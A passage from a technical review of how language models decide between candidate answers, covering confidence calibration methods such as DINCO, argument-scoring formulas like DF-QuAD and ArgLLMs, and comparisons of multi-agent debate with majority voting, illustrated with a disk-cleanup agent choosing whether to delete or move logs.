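The method separated right answers from wrong ones better than either alternative on every dataset, and it used far fewer calls than the vote. It was also better calibrated than direct questioning on every dataset except SNLI. The IMDB result is less certain than it looks, because GPT-3.5 got 95% of those reviews right, leaving only about 15 wrong answers to detect. CAPE, another method, which asks for confidence with five differently formatted prompts and averages the results, had a higher AUROC on HANS (71.9) and PIQA (87.9).

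Much of the benefit depended on also presenting the justifications in reverse order. With only one order, the method did worse on both sets of reviews than asking for confidence without justifications. This is more direct evidence about self-debate than the tests of judges above, because the model was reading its own arguments for competing candidates.

Li and colleagues also checked whether any extra reasoning would have worked as well. They replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of thought, in which the model was free to reach any answer. The AUROC fell on all six datasets, for example from 77.9 to 67.1 on SNLI. So the model benefited from reading a case for each option, including those it would not have chosen.

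The results were less consistent elsewhere. With the Chinese model GLM-4, the method scored 72.5 on CommonsenseQA and a vote scored 83.1. Gemini 1.0 Pro often ignored the instruction to justify a given candidate, and chose and explained an answer instead. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, where two models had to supply the candidates, the method scored 62.3 and a vote 62.9. These models are now old, and newer ones should at least be better at arguing for the candidate they are given.

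### Rating each candidate separately

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) object to showing a model all the candidates together. A model that sees the whole list can make its probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, even if it would have accepted any one of the candidates when shown it alone. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate call. It then divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence across all the candidates.

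In the DINCO paper's example, a model that knows nothing about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, and the total is 120%, so DINCO reduces each to 50%. If a third year also got 60%, each would fall to 33%. When the total is below 100%, DINCO leaves the confidence unchanged, in case the list of claims lacks a plausible answer. A second, much smaller model compares the claims and gives less weight to distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. DINCO then averages the adjusted confidence with the share of sampled answers that match the original one.

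On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, DINCO reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error to 0.089, compared with 0.547 for asking the model whether its answer was correct and 0.220 for a vote of ten. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding errors were 0.088, 0.409 and 0.170. DINCO and the vote were each limited to about ten calls. More votes would probably not have matched DINCO, since on easier trivia questions Qwen3-8B was still less well calibrated with a vote of 100 than with DINCO.

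These results rely on token probabilities. Without them, DINCO still had a lower calibration error than the vote, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 60.5, and the vote's was 75.0.

*Think Twice Before Trusting* also tried showing the model one justification at a time, and on five of the six datasets this was worse than showing them all together. This does not necessarily contradict the case for separate ratings, because the paper averaged the results without dividing by a total, and so did not correct for inconsistencies as DINCO does. A self-debate could combine the two ideas by showing the model one candidate at a time with the arguments for and against it, asking for a confidence score, and dividing each score by the total. Neither paper tests this.

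A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The four confidence scores for one question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

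This fits what Kumaran and colleagues found when they attributed Gemma's answer to another model. A self-debate that runs in separate calls can use this effect by presenting every candidate to the judging call as the user's text. The totals show that this reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it, so dividing by the total would still be useful.

### Confidence during a debate

Models that argue for one side also tend to overestimate how well they are doing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 simulated debates in each of four set-ups, using ten models and six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after every speech it wrote. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%.

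| Set-up | First estimate | Last estimate | Debates in which both sides claimed at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Identical copies, told that the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debates between identical copies are the closest to self-debate. The copies were told that their opponent was equally capable, and their confidence still rose by 11 points. It rose by 7 points even when the prompt gave them the correct probability. The most striking figure, 61.7%, comes from debates between different models, where each side might have had some reason to rate itself the stronger debater.

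These estimates are about winning, and a debater can expect to win with a false claim. Each debater also had a side to defend and made each estimate before reading the opponent's latest speech. A model that judges its own two cases has no assigned side and can read both in full. If it divides 100% between two candidates, it can't give 75% to each, but it could still give 90% to one that should get 60%. The study didn't measure that kind of error.

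The study suggests that a self-debate shouldn't get its confidence estimates from the same calls that argue for the candidates. If the call that argues for deleting the logs and the call that argues for moving them both return 80%, the agent has learned very little about which is better. The scores might still be useful for comparison if both calls overstate confidence equally, but the agent couldn't treat them as probabilities.

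Prasad and Nguyen also told the debaters to consider explicitly why their opponent could win, which is similar to asking for a case against one's own side. Confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67% before the debaters had read anything from the other side to 70% at the end. They were already overconfident at the start, so the instruction mostly stopped their overconfidence from growing.

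## Choosing by a formula for argument strength

When a model reads the four arguments about the logs and picks an option, it's hard to tell which argument decided the choice. With a formula, the model still writes and scores the arguments, but simple arithmetic turns the scores into a choice. Anyone can then see which argument decided it, redo the calculation, and check whether the choice changes if they correct a score they think is wrong.

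### The argument graph and the DF-QuAD rule

The formula works on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. One point is the candidate and the others are arguments. Each arrow runs from an argument to the candidate or to another argument, and represents either support or attack. Every argument has a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for how strong it is before any counterarguments count. The candidate also starts with a base score, which is 0.5 if the agent has no prior opinion. Such a graph is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework ("bipolar" because it contains both support and attack).

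Most of the studies below use a rule called DF-QuAD, which comes from research on engineering design. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, give the example of deciding whether a building's management system or its occupants should control a dining room's ventilation. Under an older rule, one weak objection to occupant control, with a base score of 0.2, cuts that option's strength from 0.95 to 0.675. Under DF-QuAD, the strength falls only to 0.85, and an objection's effect shrinks smoothly to zero as its score does.

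The rule first combines all the arguments on each side into one number:

support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the supporting arguments. The attacking arguments combine in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The stronger side then moves the candidate's starting score in proportion to the gap:

- If support is larger, strength = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack).
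- If attack is larger, strength = start − start × (attack − support).

Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that both lines reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack) when the starting score is 0.5. If arguments have supporters and attackers of their own, the program works inwards from the outermost arguments, using each one's resulting strength in place of its base score.

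Suppose the disk agent gives its arguments these scores, and both options start at 0.5:

| Candidate | Supporting arguments | Combined support | Attacking arguments | Combined attack | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the logs | Fast (0.7), free (0.4) | 0.82 | Possible investigation (0.6) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B: move the logs | Keeps the records (0.8) | 0.80 | Takes an hour (0.5), costs money (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.525 |

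For A, the combined support is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. That exceeds the attack by 0.22, so A's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61, and the agent deletes the logs. Suppose the administrator knows that the investigation is open and raises the score of that argument to 0.9. The attack on A then exceeds the support by 0.08, so A's strength falls to 0.46 and the agent chooses B. The choice changes from A to B once the score passes 0.77.

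These strengths are not probabilities. They don't have to add up to 100%, and a candidate with a strength of 0.61 won't necessarily be right 61% of the time. One advantage of the rule over a model that reads the arguments is that their order doesn't affect the result. Order could still affect the base scores if a model scores several arguments in one prompt.

### Many weak arguments

Weak arguments add up quickly under DF-QuAD. Ten supporting arguments with base scores of only 0.3 combine to 0.97, which is enough to outweigh a single objection scored at 0.9. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so it makes some sense when the ten arguments give separate reasons. But ten rewordings of one reason would also combine to 0.97, and a language model can easily produce that many.

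Long lists on both sides can also produce a near tie even when every argument against the candidate is stronger than every argument for it. For example, ten supporting arguments at 0.3 combine to 0.97 and ten attacking arguments at 0.4 combine to 0.99, which gives a strength of 0.49. A single argument with a base score of 1 has a similar effect, because it brings its side to the maximum and the other arguments on that side then make no difference.

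### ArgLLMs: judging claims with one argument per side

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) applies DF-QuAD to arguments from language models, in systems called ArgLLMs. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, in separate calls, and may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In response to another prompt, it then rates its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is compelling, taking into account whether the argument is accurate. DF-QuAD combines these scores into a strength for the claim, and the system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5.

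In one version, the claim starts at 0.5. In another, it starts at the model's confidence that the claim is true, stated without seeing any arguments. The choice of start greatly affects the result. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model Mixtral scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70, and the claim's final strength was 0.75. From a start of 0.5, the same arguments would have produced only 0.575. The published result implies a start of about 0.71, so the arguments raised the claim's strength by only about 0.04.

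The tests used 500 claims, half of them true, from each of three datasets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. Seven models judged all three datasets and GPT-4o judged only MedClaim, which makes 22 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent for the versions with one argument on each side.

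| Method | GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | Mean of all 22 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78 | 77 | 74 | 67.3 |
| Chain of thought | 79 | 75 | 72 | 68.9 |
| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 79 | 74 | 71 | 66.4 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 74 | 66 | 62 | 61.0 |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 81 | 74 | 71 | 66.7 |

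When the claim started at 0.5, ArgLLMs did worse than a direct question in 21 of the 22 combinations. When it started at the model's confidence, they did better in 8, equally well in 4 and worse in 10. Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLMs as performing comparably with chain of thought, which is reasonable for the second version. But most of that version's accuracy came from the model's initial confidence, since asking for the confidence alone was almost as accurate and adding the arguments gained only 0.3 points on average.

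*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later system, shows the same pattern. Three small models write the arguments, and GPT-4o mini scores them. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim too, instead of starting it at 0.5, raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Adding a second layer of arguments, which support or attack the first, changed accuracy by only about a point in either direction. The arguments seem to help somewhat on TruthfulClaim, where the best version reached 83.7% and GPT-4o mini alone reached 80.2%, but GPT-4o mini did better alone on MedClaim. Merging arguments with similar meanings, which should reduce double counting, lowered accuracy slightly.

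### What it means to contest a verdict

A user who disagrees with an ArgLLM can change its argument graph and predict the direction of the effect, which isn't possible when objecting to a chatbot. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument for a claim or raising the base score of an existing one never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with an argument against the claim never increases it.

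In one of their examples, Mixtral wrote a fallacious argument against a true claim and scored it at 0.9, so the system answered "false". Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the answer to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application that lets users adjust such scores with a slider. Users can also add arguments or upload documents for the model to draw on, and the application can turn information from the chat into new arguments. The administrator in the disk example could move the slider for the investigation from 0.6 to 0.9 and see the recommendation change.

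These guarantees cover the direction of a change but not its size, so a valid objection may change the scores too little to alter the verdict. They also hold when the user is mistaken or wants a particular answer. In the ventilation example, Rago and colleagues calculated that the two options would tie if the objection to occupant control had a score of 0.05. They present working backwards from an outcome to a score as a useful feature, but note that it would be undesirable where people might manipulate the result.

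The user may also reasonably dispute the formula. Freedman and colleagues tried another rule, quadratic energy, and got similar but slightly worse results. This rule adds up the scores on each side and takes the difference E. It then moves the starting score by the fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance to 1 if the supporting side has the higher total, or to 0 if the attacking side does. With the original scores for the disk, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.48. When the investigation's score rises to 0.9, A falls to 0.52 and the agent still chooses it, whereas under DF-QuAD the agent would choose B. Both rules have the guarantees about direction, so those guarantees don't determine which option the agent should choose.

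### Training the model that scores the arguments

The ArgLLM results suggest that models are poor at scoring arguments when simply asked to. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, therefore trained a scorer using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model can write any number of arguments on each side, and the claim always starts with a strength of 0.5. The system answers "false" if the claim's final strength is at most one third, "true" if at least two thirds, and "uncertain" in between.

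The scorer is a copy of Qwen3-8B with a small network on top that outputs a single number. It trains in two stages:

1. The small network learns to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when someone asks for them.
2. The scorer rates all the arguments about a claim, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The training program compares this with a target of 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. It then adjusts the scorer to reduce the squared difference.

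The second stage needs correct labels for the claims but no human ratings of the arguments. The program can calculate how much each base score contributed to the error because small changes in the scores produce small, predictable changes in the result. Suppose a false claim has the same scores as option A above, and therefore a strength of 0.61 when it should be 0. Raising the score of the only attack by 0.1 would lower the strength by 0.05. Lowering the 0.7 support by 0.1 would reduce it by 0.03, and lowering the 0.4 support by the same amount would reduce it by 0.015. Training therefore adjusts the attack's score the most.

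The researchers also trained the model that writes the arguments, using reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that earn a higher reward. The model wrote two sets of arguments for each claim. A set scored 100 points if it led to the right verdict. Otherwise, it scored lower the further the claim's strength was from the right range. For a true claim, a strength of 0.61 scored 83 points and a strength of 0 scored −100. Output that the program couldn't divide into supporting and attacking arguments scored −1,000.

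The main test set has 750 claims, split almost evenly between true, false and uncertain. A second test used 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Most of those are false, so the table gives the average accuracy across the three labels, with each label weighted equally. Guessing would score about 0.33 on either test.

| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
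| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, every base score 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, untrained scorer | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Trained generator, untrained scorer | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Scorer trained on arguments by GPT-5 | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| Scorer trained on arguments by Qwen3-8B, with extra objectives | 0.590 | 0.471 |
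| Trained generator and scorer trained on arguments by GPT-5 | 0.668 | 0.458 |

Training the scorer clearly improved accuracy on the 750 claims, from 0.585 to 0.677, and this scorer had also done best on separate validation claims. Its lead over the best direct model, which was trained on labels, is much less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.643 to 0.712 for the scorer and 0.624 to 0.692 for the direct model). Training the generator helped little, and combining the trained generator with the best scorer made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the scorer had not been trained on arguments like the ones it produced.

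On AVeriTeC, the best direct model scored higher than the best argumentative one, 0.485 to 0.471. The tests may differ because of where their claims come from. Among the 750 claims, the uncertain ones come from a dataset of controversial topics and the true and false ones from StrategyClaim, so a model could partly learn to recognise the kind of topic instead of weighing the arguments. That is harder on AVeriTeC, where claims with all three labels come from one source.

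The gain from training also depended on the model. With Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, the best trained scorer reached 0.517 on the 750 claims, compared with 0.492 for untrained scoring and 0.524 for a direct answer.

### The verdict follows from the arguments, but they may be false

When a model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the answer. A formula rules this out for the last step, because the program computes the verdict only from the starting score, the arguments' base scores and the arrows between them. Researchers call an explanation that determines the verdict in this way faithful by construction.

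That doesn't make the arguments true or complete. If the agent forgets the investigation, option A has no attack, and DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.91. If the agent invents an investigation and scores it at 0.9, the formula leads it to keep the logs because of something that doesn't exist. In both cases the verdict follows from the arguments. In the training study, Freedman and colleagues gave the model no outside evidence, and they warn that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict more believable.

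A user can also see that an argument got a base score of 0.7, but not why. Training can make these scores less accurate as ratings of argument quality. The researchers had GPT-5 write arguments of decreasing quality and measured how well each scorer reproduced the order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The untrained scorer got 0.878, while the scorer with the best accuracy on the 750 claims got 0.709. The scorer reads the claim alongside each argument, so it may partly have learned to give high scores to arguments for claims it would label true without any arguments. The verdict would then depend on the model's existing estimate of whether the claim is true, even though it appeared to be based on the arguments.

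Two extra training objectives, one for ranking arguments correctly and one for scoring paraphrases alike, raised the agreement to 0.921, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell from 0.677 to 0.584. The drop may be due to DF-QuAD rather than an unavoidable trade-off, because a scorer trained with the same objectives and the quadratic energy rule reached an accuracy of 0.680.

### Predicting who won a debate

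More recent models produce better arguments for a formula to work with. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates. For example, the model read a transcript and predicted whether the petitioner had won a US Supreme Court case, or whether a reply had changed someone's mind in an online discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments with its built-in reasoning switched off.

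| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one argument per side, starting at 0.5 | 65.7% |
| Direct answer | 74.4% |
| Chain of thought | 75.6% |
| Majority vote of five | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider, answering directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers of arguments | 78.4% |

Han and colleagues' method, Qnt-Arg, takes its starting score from Perplexity Decider, a model that scores a fixed set of options instead of writing text. DeepSeek then argues from the perspective of each speaker in the transcript, and a second layer of arguments supports or attacks the first. This puts Qnt-Arg between self-debate and multi-agent debate. It also rates each argument and its connection to the point it addresses separately, so a true but irrelevant argument has little influence.

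The test is somewhat unfair to ArgLLMs because it uses only the version that starts at 0.5, which was also the weaker one in 2024. Qnt-Arg fell to 74.8% when it started at 0.5, and to 75.3% when DeepSeek supplied the starting score. Qnt-Arg led Perplexity Decider alone by only 1.4 points. The arguments helped most when that model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

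Qnt-Arg also beat the majority vote by two points, but it took more computation. With four speakers, it writes 12 arguments before it scores anything, while the vote needs only five answers. On the Supreme Court cases, the vote did better, with 83.6% to Qnt-Arg's 81.0%.

The study also compares the formula with DeepSeek's own judgment of the same arguments. DeepSeek chose correctly 73.9% of the time when it read the arguments, and 75.1% when it also saw the graph, all the scores and Perplexity Decider's starting score. The higher figure is still 3.3 points below the formula's. DeepSeek may have given the starting score less weight than the formula did, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the formula weighed the arguments better.

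The advantage did not carry over to fact-checking with passages retrieved from the web. With ten passages per question, a version of Qnt-Arg that used quadratic energy scored 69.5% on CONFACT, a dataset of conflicting evidence, while DeepSeek scored 78.2% when it just read the passages and answered. The formula also scored lower on AVeriTeC (76.4% compared with 78.0%) but one point higher on DeepFact-Bench.

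## Self-debate and multi-agent debate compared on accuracy

A self-debate over n candidates takes one call if the model writes all its arguments and its choice in a single response. If each argument gets its own call, it takes 2n + 1 calls, 2n for the arguments and one for the choice. That makes five calls for the disk agent's two options and nine for an exam question with four options. Three agents debating for three rounds also take nine calls, as does a majority vote over nine samples.

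Equal numbers of calls can still cost different amounts, because a model also has to process everything it reads. Suppose a four-option question has 200 tokens, every argument or answer has 300, and each debater rereads all three answers from the previous round, including its own. The totals are then:

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debate in one response | 1 | 200 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
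| Majority vote of nine | 9 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| Self-debate in separate calls | 9 | 4,200 | 2,700 | 6,900 |
| Three agents, three rounds | 9 | 7,200 | 2,700 | 9,900 |

The gap widens with the size of the team, since each of ten agents would have to read ten answers per round.

### What several agents can add

Separate agents give independent first answers, so a slip in one chain of thought won't necessarily appear in the others. The agents can also rebut each other, which may expose a mistake that one agent would have missed alone. If the agents are different models, one may have information that the others lack.

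A majority vote already combines independent answers, and a vote among different models also combines different knowledge. A debate adds only rebuttal, so the most informative way to test a debate is to compare its accuracy with that of a vote among the same models.

Basic self-debate has none of these advantages. Its own advantage is that the model makes a case for every option, including options that no agent in a multi-agent debate would have chosen.

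### When agents only count each other's answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions, discussion among identical agents doesn't make them more likely to be right on average. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that chose it, including itself.

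Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five choose the right answer. Adding these votes to the starting weights gives expected weights of 6 and 4, which is still 60% for the right answer. If all five are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the belief stays at 60%, which makes it a martingale.

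A vote improves on 60%, since the majority of five independent agents is right 68% of the time. In this model, all of the improvement comes from the vote.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see, which is true of identical copies that all see each other. It also requires agents to respond only to how many others chose each answer and to ignore their arguments. This second assumption is a strong one, because agents in a debate are supposed to respond to arguments. It fails when an agent reads a correct calculation and recognises its own mistake, and training might make that happen more often.

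Choi and colleagues therefore also ran debates among five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven tasks. The best debate set-up averaged 73.8% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama, while a vote over the five first answers scored 76.9% and 72.4%. The vote also needed only five calls, at most a third as many as the debates. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the proof predicts.

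With Qwen, debate trails the vote on average only because of arithmetic. On 100 arithmetic problems, the vote scored 99% and the best debate set-up 76%. Without that task, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

The researchers also tried freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, so agents had been reaching correct answers during the discussions and then abandoning them. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers, and it also gives credit for lucky guesses. A practical version, which lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority, reached about 76%, which was better than an ordinary debate but slightly worse than the vote.

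### Correlated voters

Five copies of one model are worth less than five independent voters, because they tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, then N voters carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent agents. Adding more barely helps, since a hundred count as 1.98 and no number can count as more than two. The formula is only a rough guide, because it describes how much the share of right votes varies and not how often the majority is right.

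Discussion tends to increase the correlation, because agents move towards each other's answers. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the five agents would count as only about 1.2 independent agents. A debate could therefore make the final vote less accurate even if each agent stayed as accurate as before. This may partly explain why Qwen's average in the tests by Choi and colleagues fell from 73.8% after two rounds of discussion to 70.5% after five.

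The same problem affects self-debate, since one model's arguments for an option may all depend on the same false belief.

### Debate against a vote of the same size

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, several of them reasoning models. They had three copies of each model debate for three rounds and compared the result with a majority vote over nine samples, so both methods produced nine answers.

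| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that are correct) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Most models were already near 100% on arithmetic. On the other three question sets, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points. But majority voting did about as well as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA. Majority voting doesn't work for biographies, so the researchers pooled the claims from nine independent drafts instead.

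The debates and the votes used about the same number of output tokens. With input tokens included, the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes, enough for a vote among about 30 answers.

Discussion improved the answers overall, with agents correcting a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoning a right one in 4.0%. This doesn't prove that they weighed the arguments, because an agent that just adopts the majority answer will also make more corrections than errors if the majority is usually right. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then hardly changed over three more rounds.

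Ferreira and colleagues also found two technical faults that could distort such a test. Reasoning models write so much that the debate transcript sometimes filled the whole space available for the prompt and the answer, and the agents then returned nothing. Debate at first appeared 1.84 points worse than the vote, but the difference shrank to 0.06 points when the researchers reran the affected debates with more space. The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, some models were cut off in the middle of their reasoning. This hurt the vote more, so debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

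Mixing different models didn't give debate an advantage either. The researchers formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Combining models with different knowledge was clearly useful, though. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models scored at least 10 points higher after debating than its best member did alone. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote.

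### Debate against revising alone

A debate also gives each agent a chance to reconsider, which could help even if the agent sees no other agent's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reconsidering from the effect of reading other agents' answers. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, with a vote at the end. In the debates, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read solutions to unrelated problems.

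The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into grade-school math problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of college-level questions on subjects such as physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
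| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. It also used far fewer tokens. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen used 6,170 tokens per question when revising alone and 17,401 when debating, so self-correction's lead would have been even larger if both methods had been given the same number of tokens.

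Some of the gaps are less reliable than they look. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen averaged 66.7% with self-correction and 60.7% with debate, each in three runs over 100 questions. The self-correction runs scored 68%, 64% and 68%, and the debate runs scored 63%, 65% and 54%, so the 54% run accounts for much of the difference. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

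The agents' arguments were also rather brief. The prompt told agents to answer in at most four lines, and each agent saw no more than 140 tokens of another's reasoning. Longer arguments might give agents better reasons to change their answers, or they might just be more persuasive.

Conformity seems to be the main reason why debate did badly on MMLU-Hard. Qwen's agents ended up with the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74.3% of questions after a debate, compared with 87.7% after self-correction. So reading each other's answers led the agents to drop some right answers altogether.

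### Results that favour debate

Debate beat a vote in several comparisons. Choi and colleagues gave their Qwen agents different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, for a set of medical exam questions. The best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debate beat a vote by 0.4 points for teams of three strong models. For teams of five that included two copies of the weakest of the four models tested, debate was 2.8 points better on MMLU, though not on average across the four tasks. The researchers tested many combinations, so a few such results could arise by chance.

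The most favourable results come from *iMAD*, the 2025 paper whose self-critique prompt was discussed earlier. In its debates, which last up to five rounds, one agent is assigned to defend a first answer, another to look for faults and possibly propose an alternative, and a third to judge. The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Method | MedQA (medical exams) | MMLU | GSM8K |
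|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
| Vote of five | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Full debate | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| iMAD | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

Here the full debate beat the vote on every test with a similar amount of compute. It also beat the vote on three sets of questions about images, using fewer tokens. Assigned roles may be part of the reason, since an agent told to look for faults is less free to go along with the majority.

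The vote, however, may have been weaker than it should have been. The default temperature in these tests was 0, at which a model gives nearly the same response every time. If the vote used that setting, it counted five nearly identical answers, which could explain why it gained only 0.7 points on MedQA. The similar token use is also specific to Gemini. With GPT-5 nano, debate still beat the vote on MedQA, by 91.3% to 88.4%, but it used 46,352 tokens per question, compared with 8,417 for the vote.

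Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, point out that a majority vote can be wrong even when some agents have the right answer, and they propose that models acting as judges debate instead. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, when Qwen's agents revised alone, the vote chose the right answer on 66.7% of the questions, 21 points below the share on which at least one agent had it. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, since the questions had only four options. Debate in that study lost right answers instead of recovering them, but a better way of choosing among independent answers could still raise accuracy a lot.

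### Using self-criticism to decide when to debate

A debate can make an answer worse as well as better, so it would help to know in advance which questions need one. In the *iMAD* tests, a full debate corrected a wrong first answer on 11.9% of the MedQA questions and changed a correct one to a wrong one on 6.6%. On GSM8K, the figures were 19.1% and 14.0%.

The iMAD system starts by giving a single agent the self-critique prompt. A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the response, including the stated confidence, sentence complexity, and the numbers of hedging words such as "maybe" and contrasting words such as "however". A small neural network uses these features to estimate whether a debate is unnecessary, with a score from 0 to 1. The system runs a full debate if the score is below 0.7 and otherwise keeps the first answer.

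The researchers trained this network on two other datasets, using labels for whether the agent's answer was correct. They had also tried labels for whether a debate fixed a wrong answer, but this happened in only 6% to 9% of cases, and the network learned to start hardly any debates. The final network therefore mainly detects doubtful answers. Features of the self-criticism were among those that influenced it most.

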